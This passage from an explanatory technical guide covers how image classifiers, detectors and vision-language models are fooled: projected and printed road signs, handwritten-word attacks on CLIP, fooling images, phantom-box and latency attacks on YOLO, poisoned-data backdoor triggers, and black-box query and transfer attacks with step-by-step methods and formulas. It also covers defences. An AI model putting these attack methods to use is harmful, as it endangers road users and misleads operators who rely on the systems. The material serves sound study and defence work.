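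An attacker can also leave the image in place. In the 2026 paper *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a projector cast false lane lines onto a test track throughout an eight-second attack, so a check for brief images would not have detected them.

### A second sensor

The Tesla in these tests also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a pedestrian where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues think it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car treats an object as real if the camera detects it, even when the other sensors do not.

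An invented example shows why a manufacturer might choose this policy. Suppose a camera finds 95% of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of situations without one, while a radar finds 90% and gives a false alarm in 1%. If the errors of the two sensors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for braking | Real obstacles found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 95% | 0.1% |
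| Either sensor | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| Both sensors | 85.5% | 0.001% |

Requiring both the camera and the radar to detect an obstacle before the car brakes would prevent nearly all braking for projected pedestrians, because the radar would rarely detect anything in the same place. But the car would also miss 14.5% of real obstacles, almost three times as many as with the camera alone. A manufacturer that mainly fears hitting people will not accept this, so its cars will remain easier to fool with a projector. The car could instead brake gently when only one sensor detects an obstacle and harder when both do, although even gentle braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

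### Checking light, surface, context and depth

Nassi and colleagues proposed a check that needs only the camera. Their software, GhostBusters, examines each road sign that a detector reports, using four small neural networks that receive different information:

- **Light:** the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign is often brighter than a real one.
- **Surface:** the cropped sign in colour. Bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
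- **Context:** the area around the sign, with the sign itself removed. A sign belongs on a post, not in the middle of the road or in the sky.
- **Depth:** how far each part of the picture moves between frames. As the car drives, nearby things shift more than distant ones, as in the example with two cameras, but all parts of a flat projection shift together with the surface behind it.

A fifth network combines the outputs of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. The researchers didn't train a single network on the whole picture because they expected it to rely mostly on brightness, the most obvious clue, and to fail when an attacker changed the brightness. For the same reason, GhostBusters held up better than any of the four networks alone when the researchers altered images to mislead it.

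GhostBusters was trained and tested on dashcam video of real signs on city streets at night and of signs projected onto nine surfaces. It rejected 99.4% of the projected signs without rejecting any real ones, compared with 97.6% for a single network. Between 81% and 99.7% of the projected signs misled the seven sign detectors tested without GhostBusters, and the average fell below 1% when it was added.

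The zero rate of rejected real signs matters most for safety, since a car that ignores real stop signs is more dangerous than one that stops for false ones. But the researchers set the threshold so that this rate would be zero on their data. Even if they hadn't, finding no errors among $n$ real signs would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about $3/n$. The test set had 5,108 images, including the projections, so the true rate could be one in 1,700 or higher. The test images also came from the same recordings as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in other cities, with other cameras or in other weather.

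### Printed signs

Printed pictures work in daylight, when projections are weak. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a printing house's network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed, without ever having to go near the road. The sign is too faint for the printing staff or drivers to notice, but a driver-assistance system detects it as a real sign when the advertisement appears on a billboard or a bus.

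Most of the checks above are much less useful here, because the sign does not glow, is on a smooth surface, and stays in place for weeks. Depth can distinguish a pedestrian from a picture of one, but it does not help with road signs or lane markings, because the real ones are also flat printed surfaces. For signs, an operator has to rely on context. A stop sign in the middle of a larger printed rectangle, or one that moves with a bus, is almost certainly not an instruction to the driver. A map of real signs would provide independent evidence, although it would not include temporary signs at roadworks.

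### Written words

Some models also report an object when a picture contains its written name but not the object itself. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, each of which produces a vector. OpenAI trained it on pictures with captions, so that the vector of a picture would be similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a picture, software compares its vector $v$ with the vector $t_k$ of a short text for each label, such as "a photo of an apple":

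$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\| \, \|t_k\|}$$

CLIP chooses the label with the highest similarity. Nothing in this training teaches it to distinguish an object from its written name. A photograph of a bakery's sign or a cereal box often has a caption that repeats the printed words, so a model that responds to those words will match more pictures with their captions. The note on the apple therefore moves the picture's vector towards that of the text "iPod". A small move can be enough to change the label, because CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before the softmax. With two labels, a lead of 0.02 in similarity gives a score of 88%.

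*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that many single units inside CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to words about it. One unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. The researchers used these responses to choose words for a larger test, in which software wrote the same text in eight places on each of 1,000 photographs. In one example, a picture of a chihuahua scored 17.5% for "Chihuahua", the highest of any label. With "pizza" written across it, the picture scored 83.7% for "pizza" and 1.5% for "Chihuahua".

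*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that writing "trash" produced the label "waste container" for 95.4% of the photographs, "shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2%, and "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%. The text changed only about 8% of the pixels. The researchers had selected these words because they worked, so a random word would probably do worse. But anyone with a pen can carry out this attack without knowing the model's parameters.

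It is unclear whether CLIP confuses the apple with an iPod or only outputs the wrong label. The classifier had to choose one label from a list that did not include "an apple with a note that says iPod", and the vector may well contain information about both the fruit and the word. A service that returns "iPod" has made a false detection either way, but the difference matters for fixing the error, because improving the final step, which chooses the label, can only help if the vector still contains information about the apple.

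### How much do written words affect newer models?

For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The collection has 1,162 photographs with 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, some of them relevant to traffic, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the colour of the note. Each model tested then had to choose between the object and the word.

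The readable notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. The table shows one of these models and several vision-language models, which had to choose (a) or (b) when asked what the picture showed.

| Model | Correct with the word covered | Correct with the word readable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
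| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the CLIP model chose the label on the note about twice as often as the object's. Both LLaVA models in the table use the same CLIP model as their image encoder, yet the larger one was right 84.9% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and a larger language model makes better use of it. This supports the view that CLIP had not confused the apple with an iPod, and that much of the error arises when the model chooses a label.

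The strongest commercial models in the test made few errors, and newer models have since replaced them. The test offered the written word as one of only two answers, which probably makes the error more likely than an open question would. But some services set much the same choice, for example if a platform asks a model whether each upload shows a gun and one upload is a picture of the word "gun".

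Size alone did not protect a model, as the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Training data made a large difference among models of CLIP's type. One design scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with readable notes, depending on its training images. Using one model to select another's training data can also pass on the weakness. When developers used OpenAI's CLIP to select the training pictures that best matched their captions, the resulting model scored 71%, compared with 89% for one trained on the unfiltered collection. CLIP probably gives higher scores to pictures in which the words of the caption are visible, so the new model learns from them to rely on text as well.

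Larger notes lowered accuracy more than smaller ones. Models that divide the picture into smaller patches, and so can probably make out finer writing, were generally more susceptible. An operator who switches to a model that is better at reading documents should therefore repeat the test for this error.

### Reading the text separately

In Westerhoff and colleagues' test, covering the word restored accuracy to at least 97% for every model in the table. An operator can therefore run text recognition on each image, cover any text it finds, and classify the image again. If the service reports a taxi only before the text is covered, the label depended on the text. The service can then return "taxi" as text found in the image instead of reporting a vehicle.

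The software has to cover all the text, not just words that match the reported label, because "meow" produced "Siamese cat" and dollar signs produced "piggy bank". It will miss some handwriting, so the result would be worse in practice than in the test by Westerhoff and colleagues, who knew where every note was.

Covering text can also remove useful evidence. The word on the roof of a real taxi helps to distinguish it from an ordinary car, and a medicine bottle may be impossible to identify without its label. If the service's answer changes from "taxi" to "car" when the text is covered, it can reasonably keep "taxi", because the picture still shows a vehicle, but if the answer changes to "clock", it should drop "taxi". Only images that contain text need to be classified again with the text covered, so the check adds little processing for a service that mostly receives photographs without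 text.

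## Why do repeating patterns and textures receive confident labels?

Some images show no object and contain no words, yet a classifier gives them a label with a score close to 1. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called these fooling images and produced them for most of the 1,000 labels of AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time. The image that scored as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the one for a remote control had a grid of buttons. People can often see where the label came from once they know it, but few would guess it from the image alone.

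### How the images evolved

Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each label. At each step, it picked one of these images, changed it at random, and ran the result through AlexNet. If the changed image scored higher than the current best for any label, it replaced that image. The algorithm needed only the network's scores, not its parameters or gradients.

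The scores depended on how the algorithm built an image. When it changed pixels independently, the images looked like television static. Their median score was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 labels had an image that scored at least 99%. In the other version, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position. The network could include a sine wave, which repeats a shape across the image, or a bell curve, which makes the image symmetrical. These images had a median score of 88.1% after 5,000 generations, about the same as real photographs.

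Many of these images repeated the same element. To test whether the repetition was just a side effect of the sine waves, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand. The score fell slightly in many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have given a lower score to an image with too many buttons. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the arrangement of the whole object.

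### Adding up repeated evidence

A simplified version of ResNet-50, a later classifier, shows how repetition can raise a score. ResNet-50 divides the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, measures each feature in every cell, and averages the feature over all 49 cells. Suppose that one feature responds to red stitching, and that the logit for "baseball" is simply the average of this feature. Each cell with stitching contributes 10, the others contribute 0, and the other 999 labels all have a logit of 0. With $n$ patterned cells, the logit and the softmax score are

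$$z = \frac{10n}{49}, \qquad p = \frac{e^z}{e^z + 999}$$

| Cells with stitching | Logit | Score for "baseball" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 4.1 | 5.6% |
| 34 | 6.9 | 51% |
| 40 | 8.2 | 78% |
| 45 | 9.2 | 91% |
| 49 | 10.0 | 96% |

A photograph of a baseball might have stitching in only five cells, and would need other features, such as a round outline, to get a high score. The pattern gets there with stitching alone. Removing four copies from a full grid lowers the score from 96% to 91%, a small drop like those that Nguyen and colleagues saw. (AlexNet does not average in this way, but its last layers also add up evidence from different parts of the image.)

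The average is the same whether the forty cells form a circle or are scattered across the image. Averaging helps the network recognise a baseball anywhere in a photograph, but it discards the arrangement of the cells. Taking the largest value would not solve this, because a single patterned cell would then be enough for a score of 96%. Real networks are less extreme than this example because the features in each cell also depend on a wide area around it and can respond to larger shapes.

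AlexNet was hardest to fool on its many labels for cat and dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the network had seen more pictures of these animals, or because an image that raises one breed's score also raises the scores of similar breeds, which splits the probability among them. If the second explanation is right, a service that adds up the breed scores and reports "dog" would lose this protection.

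### Do the same images fool other networks?

Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting values. About 64% of the images evolved on one copy got the same top label from the other, but only 6% scored at least 99% on both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, 17% to 21% of the images kept their top label. With 1,000 possible labels, this is far more than chance, so the two networks must have learned some of the same features.

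The researchers then added 9,000 fooling images to AlexNet's training data under a new label. When they ran the algorithm against the retrained network, the median score of the new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had partly learned to recognise how the images were made, since it also gave the new label to 45 of 70 images that people had bred with the same kind of pattern generator, many of them recognisable pictures. Patterns from a different source might therefore still have fooled it. For a classifier of handwritten digits, even 15 rounds of retraining did not help.

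### Texture and shape

Fur, bricks and leaves are repeating patterns too, and they often help to identify an object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested how a network labels a picture when its texture and shape belong to different objects. They used software to combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 labelled this picture "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three labels.

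The full test had 1,280 such pictures and 16 possible answers. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 42.9% of AlexNet's. A large share of answers matched neither, because many pictures were hard to recognise.

Some of the textures in this test were photographs of many identical objects, such as bottles side by side. A network that relies on texture may therefore respond to a stack or a pile much as it responds to a patterned cloth. This could be why a model labelled stacked oranges as a "puck" in the search by Augustin and colleagues, though nobody has tested that explanation.

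Networks may rely on texture because it is nearly sufficient for the task they train on, so training does little to make them learn overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that examine an image only in small patches and add up the evidence. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, each about 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image, the networks ranked the correct label in their top five for 70% of photographs. With 33 × 33 pixels, they did so for 86%, not far below the 93% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

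Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data, not the design of the network. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Training on both kinds of image, followed by more training on ordinary photographs, raised accuracy to 76.7%. A network that relies more on shape should be less likely to report a leopard when it sees a leopard-print cushion, but the researchers did not measure false detections on pictures without the object.

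These networks are now very old, but researchers are still working on the problem, as the title of *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) indicates. Because training data matters so much, the figures for ResNet-50 are a poor guide to how a current classifier or vision-language model behaves. It is also unclear how often images like those of Nguyen and colleagues would fool current models. An operator can learn more by sending the service photographs of fabrics, tiles, fences and stacked goods and counting the labels for objects that are not there.

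### Confidence far from the training data

Fooling images can receive high scores even though they look nothing like the photographs in the training set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks the score can approach 1 as an input moves further from the training data.

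The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. For all inputs that switch on the same units, the logit of label $k$ is a linear function of the pixel values, $v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Now multiply every pixel value by a growing number $\alpha$. There are only finitely many combinations of units, and beyond some value of $\alpha$ the combination no longer changes. From then on, the lead of label $k$ over label $j$ is

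$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

For almost every input, one label has the largest $v_k \cdot x$. As the input is multiplied by a larger $\alpha$, that label's lead over every other label grows without limit, and its softmax score approaches 1. With two labels and equal constants $a_k$ and $a_j$, a lead of 1 gives a score of 73%. Multiplying the input by 5 raises the score to 99.3%, and multiplying it by 10 raises it to 99.995%. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the logits by 2 only means that $\alpha$ has to be twice as large.

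Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and nobody can multiply them indefinitely. They therefore ran an experiment in which they multiplied random noise until a classifier with ten labels gave it a score of 99.9%, which typically took a factor of 8.1. They then reduced every value above the maximum to the maximum, which made the noise a valid image again. At a factor of 8.1, this changes about 88% of the values and leaves a mostly white image with darker specks. The classifier still gave 99.9% of these images a score above 95%.

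A repeating pattern can have a similar effect without any change in brightness. In the baseball example, going from 5 patterned cells to 40 multiplies the averaged feature by eight, which may make it much larger than in any training photograph.

Hein and colleagues also trained the same classifier to give equal scores to all labels when it received noise. Its average top score on ordinary noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten labels, and it remained as accurate as before. But on photographs of unfamiliar objects, which customers are more likely to upload than noise, the average only fell from 75.7% to 74.4%.

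Many newer models rescale the values between their layers, which largely cancels a change in overall brightness. The proof does not cover these models, but their scores on unfamiliar images may still be high.

### HyperFace

In *HyperFace*, the artist Adam Harvey describes a textile print full of false faces, which appeared on a scarf at the Sundance Film Festival in 2017. The wearer's face stays visible, but Harvey hopes that software which keeps only the largest or highest-scoring face will choose one on the scarf instead. If a service counts people, the false faces would inflate its count.

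The print targets the default frontal-face detector in OpenCV, a free, widely used software library. This detector uses the Viola-Jones method, which is older than today's neural networks. It moves a small window across a greyscale image and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. In most faces, the eyes are darker than the cheeks below them and the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes. The detector rejects a window as soon as it fails one stage of these comparisons, and treats it as a possible face if it passes them all. A pattern with dark and light blocks in the right places can pass without looking much like a face to a person.

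A face detector based on a neural network has learned different features from different photographs, so it may not give the same blocks a high score. Harvey says HyperFace worked because so many systems used the same OpenCV file, which is no longer the case. He did not design the print for any other algorithm or test it on one, and he no longer considers it useful as camouflage.

Harvey's evidence is a set of pictures of the detector's output, with many boxes around faces that do not exist. For one picture, he lowered the minimum face size to 24 pixels and made the detector search in finer steps, because the scarf includes small false faces. The pictures show that the print could work on the detector it was designed to fool, but not how often it would work on a moving person, at various distances, with ordinary settings. Measuring that would require filming people with and without the scarf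 and counting the false faces.

### Adding objects to an empty scene

An attacker with access to a detector's parameters can calculate a pattern that makes it report objects that aren't there. Detectors in the widely used YOLO family score a fixed set of candidate boxes across the whole image, including sky and empty road. Each box gets one score for containing any object and another for each label. The software multiplies the object score by each label score and keeps the box if a product exceeds a threshold, often 0.25.

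Suppose a candidate in the sky has an object score of 0.02 and a "car" score of 0.1, for a product of 0.002. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects these scores, changes all the pixels slightly to raise the scores, and repeats. If the scores reach 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.3 and the detector reports a car in the sky.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, did this for thousands of candidates at once. Their software minimised the average shortfall

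$$0.25 - s_{\text{object}} \cdot s_{\text{car}}$$

over all candidates below the threshold. Once a candidate passes the threshold it drops out of the formula, so the search concentrates on the rest. The result was a single pattern that an attacker could add to every frame of a video. Random noise of the same strength did not work.

Many of these false boxes can survive non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box only if its overlap with a higher-scoring one exceeds a limit, here 0.45. For two squares of side $s$, one shifted sideways by $d$, the overlap is $(s-d)/(s+d)$. With a shift of 8 pixels, two squares 40 pixels wide overlap by 0.67, so non-maximum suppression deletes one, but two squares 16 pixels wide overlap by only 0.33, so both remain. Shapira and colleagues therefore also made their software shrink the boxes.

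On an ordinary driving image, about 80 candidates passed the threshold. One version of the pattern raised this to about 9,000, while the detector still found 77% of the objects it had reported before. A stronger version produced 19,200 candidates, but the detector found only 18% of the original objects. Someone watching the output would be more likely to notice the stronger attack, because real cars would disappear from it.

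### Slowing the system

The extra boxes also take time to process. If hardly any boxes overlap, the software compares the highest-scoring box with all the others, the next one with all that remain, and so on. For $n$ boxes this makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. (Shapira and colleagues call the worst case factorial, but this sum is only quadratic.)

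The measured delay was much smaller than expected from these numbers, because a graphics processor makes many comparisons at once. On video, overlap removal took 40.5 milliseconds per frame instead of 3, and the whole process took 62.2 instead of 24.7. The detector's speed fell from about 40 frames per second to 16. A car using the detector could react later to a real pedestrian, in addition to detecting false objects.

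The attack depends heavily on the exact model. The pattern for one version of YOLO had no effect on two others, but a pattern computed on all three worked on each. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent test of four such attacks on 15 YOLO models. None of the four worked on versions or sizes of YOLO other than the one it was made for, and patterns meant to work on any image failed on images from a different collection. An attacker without access to the model has to use other methods, such as the one in *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024), which according to the same survey caused false detections in Google's Vision API.

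In the independent test, lowering the maximum number of boxes the software returns from 300 to 10 left six to eight boxes per attacked image, compared with five on ordinary images. This is an easy way to limit the number of false detections, but they can displace real objects from the ten places. It also does not speed up overlap removal, because the software applies the limit afterwards.

### Newer detectors

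Some newer detectors skip overlap removal, so extra boxes can't slow that step. Crafted patterns still make these detectors report objects that aren't there. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) computed a separate pattern for each of three such detectors, changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels, and tested the patterns on 593 new frames of driving video. They also measured the effect on a tracker, software that follows objects by matching each box with boxes from earlier frames.

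| Detector | Boxes per frame without the pattern | Boxes per frame with it | Tracking time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 | 9.1 | × 1.25 | × 1.11 |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 | 14.2 | × 1.59 | × 1.24 |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 | 65.4 | × 2.22 | × 1.22 |

The detectors took as long as before because they score the same number of candidates for every image. The tracker took longer because it compares every new box with every object it is following, and it keeps following a false object for a while after its box disappears. The total delay was modest, and the system still processed each frame within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second.

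Larger changes had far greater effects. With changes of up to 32 levels, YOLO26 returned about 98 boxes per frame and YOLOv10 about 238. A pattern computed for one frame was also more effective than a general one. In one example, it raised the number of boxes from 7 to 40 with changes of at most 8 levels.

The experiment counted boxes without checking them against the real objects in each frame, so a few of the additional boxes may be correct. It also assumed that the attacker has the model and can alter images between the camera and the detector. An attacker with that access could do other harm, such as replacing the video. The results show that these newer detectors are still vulnerable to crafted patterns, but not that a printed pattern beside the road would have the same effect. The YOLO models were also the smallest versions, and larger ones might respond differently. Other researchers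 have trained detectors to resist attacks that create false objects, as in *Can't Slow me Down* (2024).

### Implanted triggers

All the patterns above exploit features that a model has learned from ordinary training data. By contrast, an implanted trigger, or backdoor, works only if someone has tampered with the model, usually by poisoning its training data. For example, an attacker could paste a small chequered square into pictures of empty roads and add a false box labelled "person" next to each square. A detector trained on these pictures learns to report a person wherever the square appears.

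A trigger can also make a detector mislabel a real object or miss it (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, *ODPure*, 2026). Without the trigger, the detector works normally, so an accuracy test on ordinary images will not detect the problem.

The attacker chooses the trigger before training and can use almost any pattern, whereas a fooling image has to match features that the model already responds to. This freedom also makes hard negatives less useful against triggers than against patterned fabrics that produce false detections, because an operator can't collect examples of a trigger that nobody has noticed. The risk is greatest for operators who use a model from an unknown source or train on images that outsiders can contribute.

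Zeng and colleagues found that image distortions affect triggers and real objects differently. In a detector with a trigger that made objects disappear, blurring the image greatly weakened the trigger, while changing the contrast had almost no effect on it. Real objects became harder to detect by similar amounts under all the distortions. Their defence, ODPure, therefore makes many distorted copies of each image, restores them with an image generator, runs the detector on every copy, and keeps the boxes detected in most of the copies.

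In one test, a trigger that changed the labels of objects reduced a detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, to 0.4%. ODPure raised it to 52.0% and cut the trigger's success rate to 1.5%. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, so a customer could use it with a cloud service. But the customer would have to pay for many requests per image, and the extra processing would probably make the method too slow for a car.

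## How can someone craft a false label without access to the model?

Shapira and colleagues put false cars in an empty sky by using the detector's parameters to calculate how each pixel affected the scores. A customer of a cloud service sees only the service's answers. Researchers call an attack under this restriction a black-box attack, and there are two main kinds. In a query attack, the attacker sends many slightly different versions of an image and learns from the answers which changes help. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the image using surrogate models, which are other models with public parameters, and then submits it to the service.

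In 2017, an attack needed roughly 20,000 queries to make Google's labelling service report a dog in a photograph of skiers. Transfer attacks have since become much more effective. In August 2026, they made five recent commercial models describe the wrong picture in two thirds of attempts, without querying those models beforehand.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who wants to raise a label's score needs the score's gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. Without the model's parameters, the attacker could estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one pixel value at a time and comparing the scores. For a 299 × 299 colour image, this would take 536,406 queries per gradient, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018). An attack needs many gradients.

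They instead changed all the pixel values at once, using random noise:

$$g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\big[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the current image and $f(x)$ is the service's score for the wanted label. Each $u_i$ is a noise pattern with one random number per pixel value, $n$ is the number of patterns, and $\sigma$ sets the noise's strength. For each pattern, the attacker makes two copies of the image, adding the noise to one and subtracting it from the other. The pattern counts towards the estimate $g$ as it is if adding it gives the higher score, and with its signs reversed if subtracting it does. Patterns count more when the difference between the two scores is larger.

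Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the wanted label scores 0.300. The attacker sets $\sigma$ to 0.01 and tries the patterns (1, −1) and (1, 1). The two copies for (1, −1) score 0.302 and 0.298, and those for (1, 1) score 0.304 and 0.296. The factor in front of the sum is 25, so

$$g = 25 \times \big[0.004 \times (1, -1) + 0.008 \times (1, 1)\big] = (0.3,\ 0.1)$$

Raising the first pixel value therefore increases the score three times as fast as raising the second.

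Two patterns are enough for an image with two values, but a real image had 268,203 values, and Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 noisy copies, or 25 pairs, per estimate. Such an estimate has a correlation of roughly $\sqrt{25/268{,}203}$, or 0.01, with the true gradient, so most of each step is random error. The attack still works because these errors partly cancel over hundreds of steps, while the small useful part adds up.

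After each estimate, the software moves every pixel value slightly in the direction given by the sign of $g$, then moves any value outside the perturbation budget back to the nearest limit. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on a classifier with 1,000 labels, using 1,000 photographs, a randomly chosen false label for each, and a budget of about 13 of 255 brightness levels. They got the chosen label for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives the same success rate with a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is probably so much higher than the median because a few photographs needed far more queries than the rest.

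### From a dog to a group of skiers

Google's Cloud Vision service was harder to attack than this classifier because it returned only a short list of labels. For a photograph of skiers, the list contained "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". Adding small amounts of noise would not have brought "dog" onto the list, so the attacker would have had no "dog" scores to compare.

Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph of a dog, for which the service already returned "dog", and gradually turned it into the photograph of the skiers:

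1. The software sets a wide limit on how far each pixel value may be from its value in the skiers' photograph, and moves any value outside the limit to its edge.
2. It estimates the gradient of the "dog" score and changes the picture to raise that score.
3. It narrows the limit slightly. If "dog" would drop out of the list, it tries a smaller change or returns to a wider limit.
4. It repeats these steps until the limit is as narrow as the budget and "dog" is the top label.

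For example, a pixel value might be 200 in the dog's photograph and 100 in the skiers'. With a limit of 128 levels, it can stay at 200. A limit of 60 lowers its maximum to 160, and a limit of 25 lowers it to 125. By the end, the picture looks like the skiers with some noise, and that noise must contain whatever still raises the score for "dog".

The final budget was 25.5 levels. The service labelled the finished picture "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87%, "snow" at 84% and "arctic" at 70%. The scenery labels were correct, but the picture contained no dog, and the "dog" score would pass a 90% threshold.

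Ilyas and colleagues did not publish the number of queries for this picture. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) puts it at about 20,000, spread over some 170 gradient estimates. Ilyas and colleagues mention that a competing service, Clarifai, charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so 20,000 queries would have cost only $42 there. But thousands of almost identical uploads are easy to notice in a service's logs.

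The attack by LabSix, a group of MIT students, produced one published picture that Google's service gave a false label chosen by the students. Readers of LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) could download the picture and submit it to the service themselves. One picture shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. Google has had nine years to replace the model, so the attack is now mainly of historical interest and is weak evidence about the service today.

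Query attacks are also much harder when the picture has to work from different angles. Ilyas and colleagues tested ten images, looking for changes that would still work when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They succeeded for 95.7% of the rotated copies, but needed an average of 3.78 million queries per image. An attacker who wanted to hold a printed picture up to a camera would need changes that tolerate rotation in a similar way, since the camera would rarely be exactly level with the picture.

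### Services that return only labels

Some services, such as photo apps that tag a user's pictures, return labels without scores. For these, Ilyas and colleagues made 50 copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and used the wanted label's average rank in place of $f(x)$ in the formula. If "dog" stays on the list in 45 of the 50 copies, the picture is probably further from losing the label than if it stays in 30.

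When a service hides its scores, an attacker needs 50 queries to estimate each score and 2,500 for one gradient estimate. The attack worked for 90% of 100 photographs, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 54 times the median of 49,624 when the classifier returned its top label with a score. At Clarifai's price, the attack without scores would cost about $6,500 per picture. But hiding the scores would also take them away from honest customers, who need them to set their own thresholds.

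In 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran fooled Google's video labelling service without having to estimate anything. They inserted an unrelated picture into videos once every two seconds, which is one frame in 50 at 25 frames per second, and the service returned labels only for that picture. The service presumably examined only a small sample of the frames. Requiring a label to appear in several neighbouring frames would stop this version of the attack, but the service would then also miss real objects that appear only briefly.

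Attackers can combine a few queries with surrogate models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports an attack on Google Cloud Vision that used 20 surrogates and a budget of 12 levels. The attack changed the service's top label for 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. Any change to the top label counted as a success, so a change from "dog" to "dog like mammal" would have counted even though it is not a false detection. This figure is therefore not comparable with the results for chosen labels.

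### Matching features across several models

A transfer attack works because models trained on similar photographs learn some of the same features. This is also why a fifth of the fooling images kept their label when Nguyen and colleagues moved them from one network to another. Transferring a chosen label used to be difficult. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of the images built on surrogate models got the intended label.

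Newer attacks aim at a target image instead of a label. The attacker chooses this image, which the model should describe, and a source image, which people will see. Software then changes the source image until the surrogates' encoders produce nearly the same vectors for it as for the target. Many vision-language models have an encoder like CLIP's, so the vectors may also be similar in the attacked model. If they are, its language model receives vectors close to the target's and describes the target image.

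Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, developed the strongest such attack in their comparison of eight. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a vision-language model in the terms used here.) For each surrogate, their software minimises

$$L = \big(1 - \cos(z, z^*)\big) + 2\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\big(1 - S_{ij}\big)$$

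The first part compares the images as a whole. The encoder summarises the altered source as the vector $z$ and the target as $z^*$, and the cosine between them is the similarity measure CLIP uses to choose a label.

The second part compares details. An encoder also produces a vector for each small patch of an image, and the software sorts these vectors into ten groups per image, which might correspond to fur, grass or sky. $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between group $i$ in the altered source and group $j$ in the target, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that the software gives to this pair. It gives most weight to pairs that already match well, so a group with no good counterpart counts for less. If the software forced every group to match something, it might alter a patch of sky so that it resembles fur only in that one encoder's vectors.

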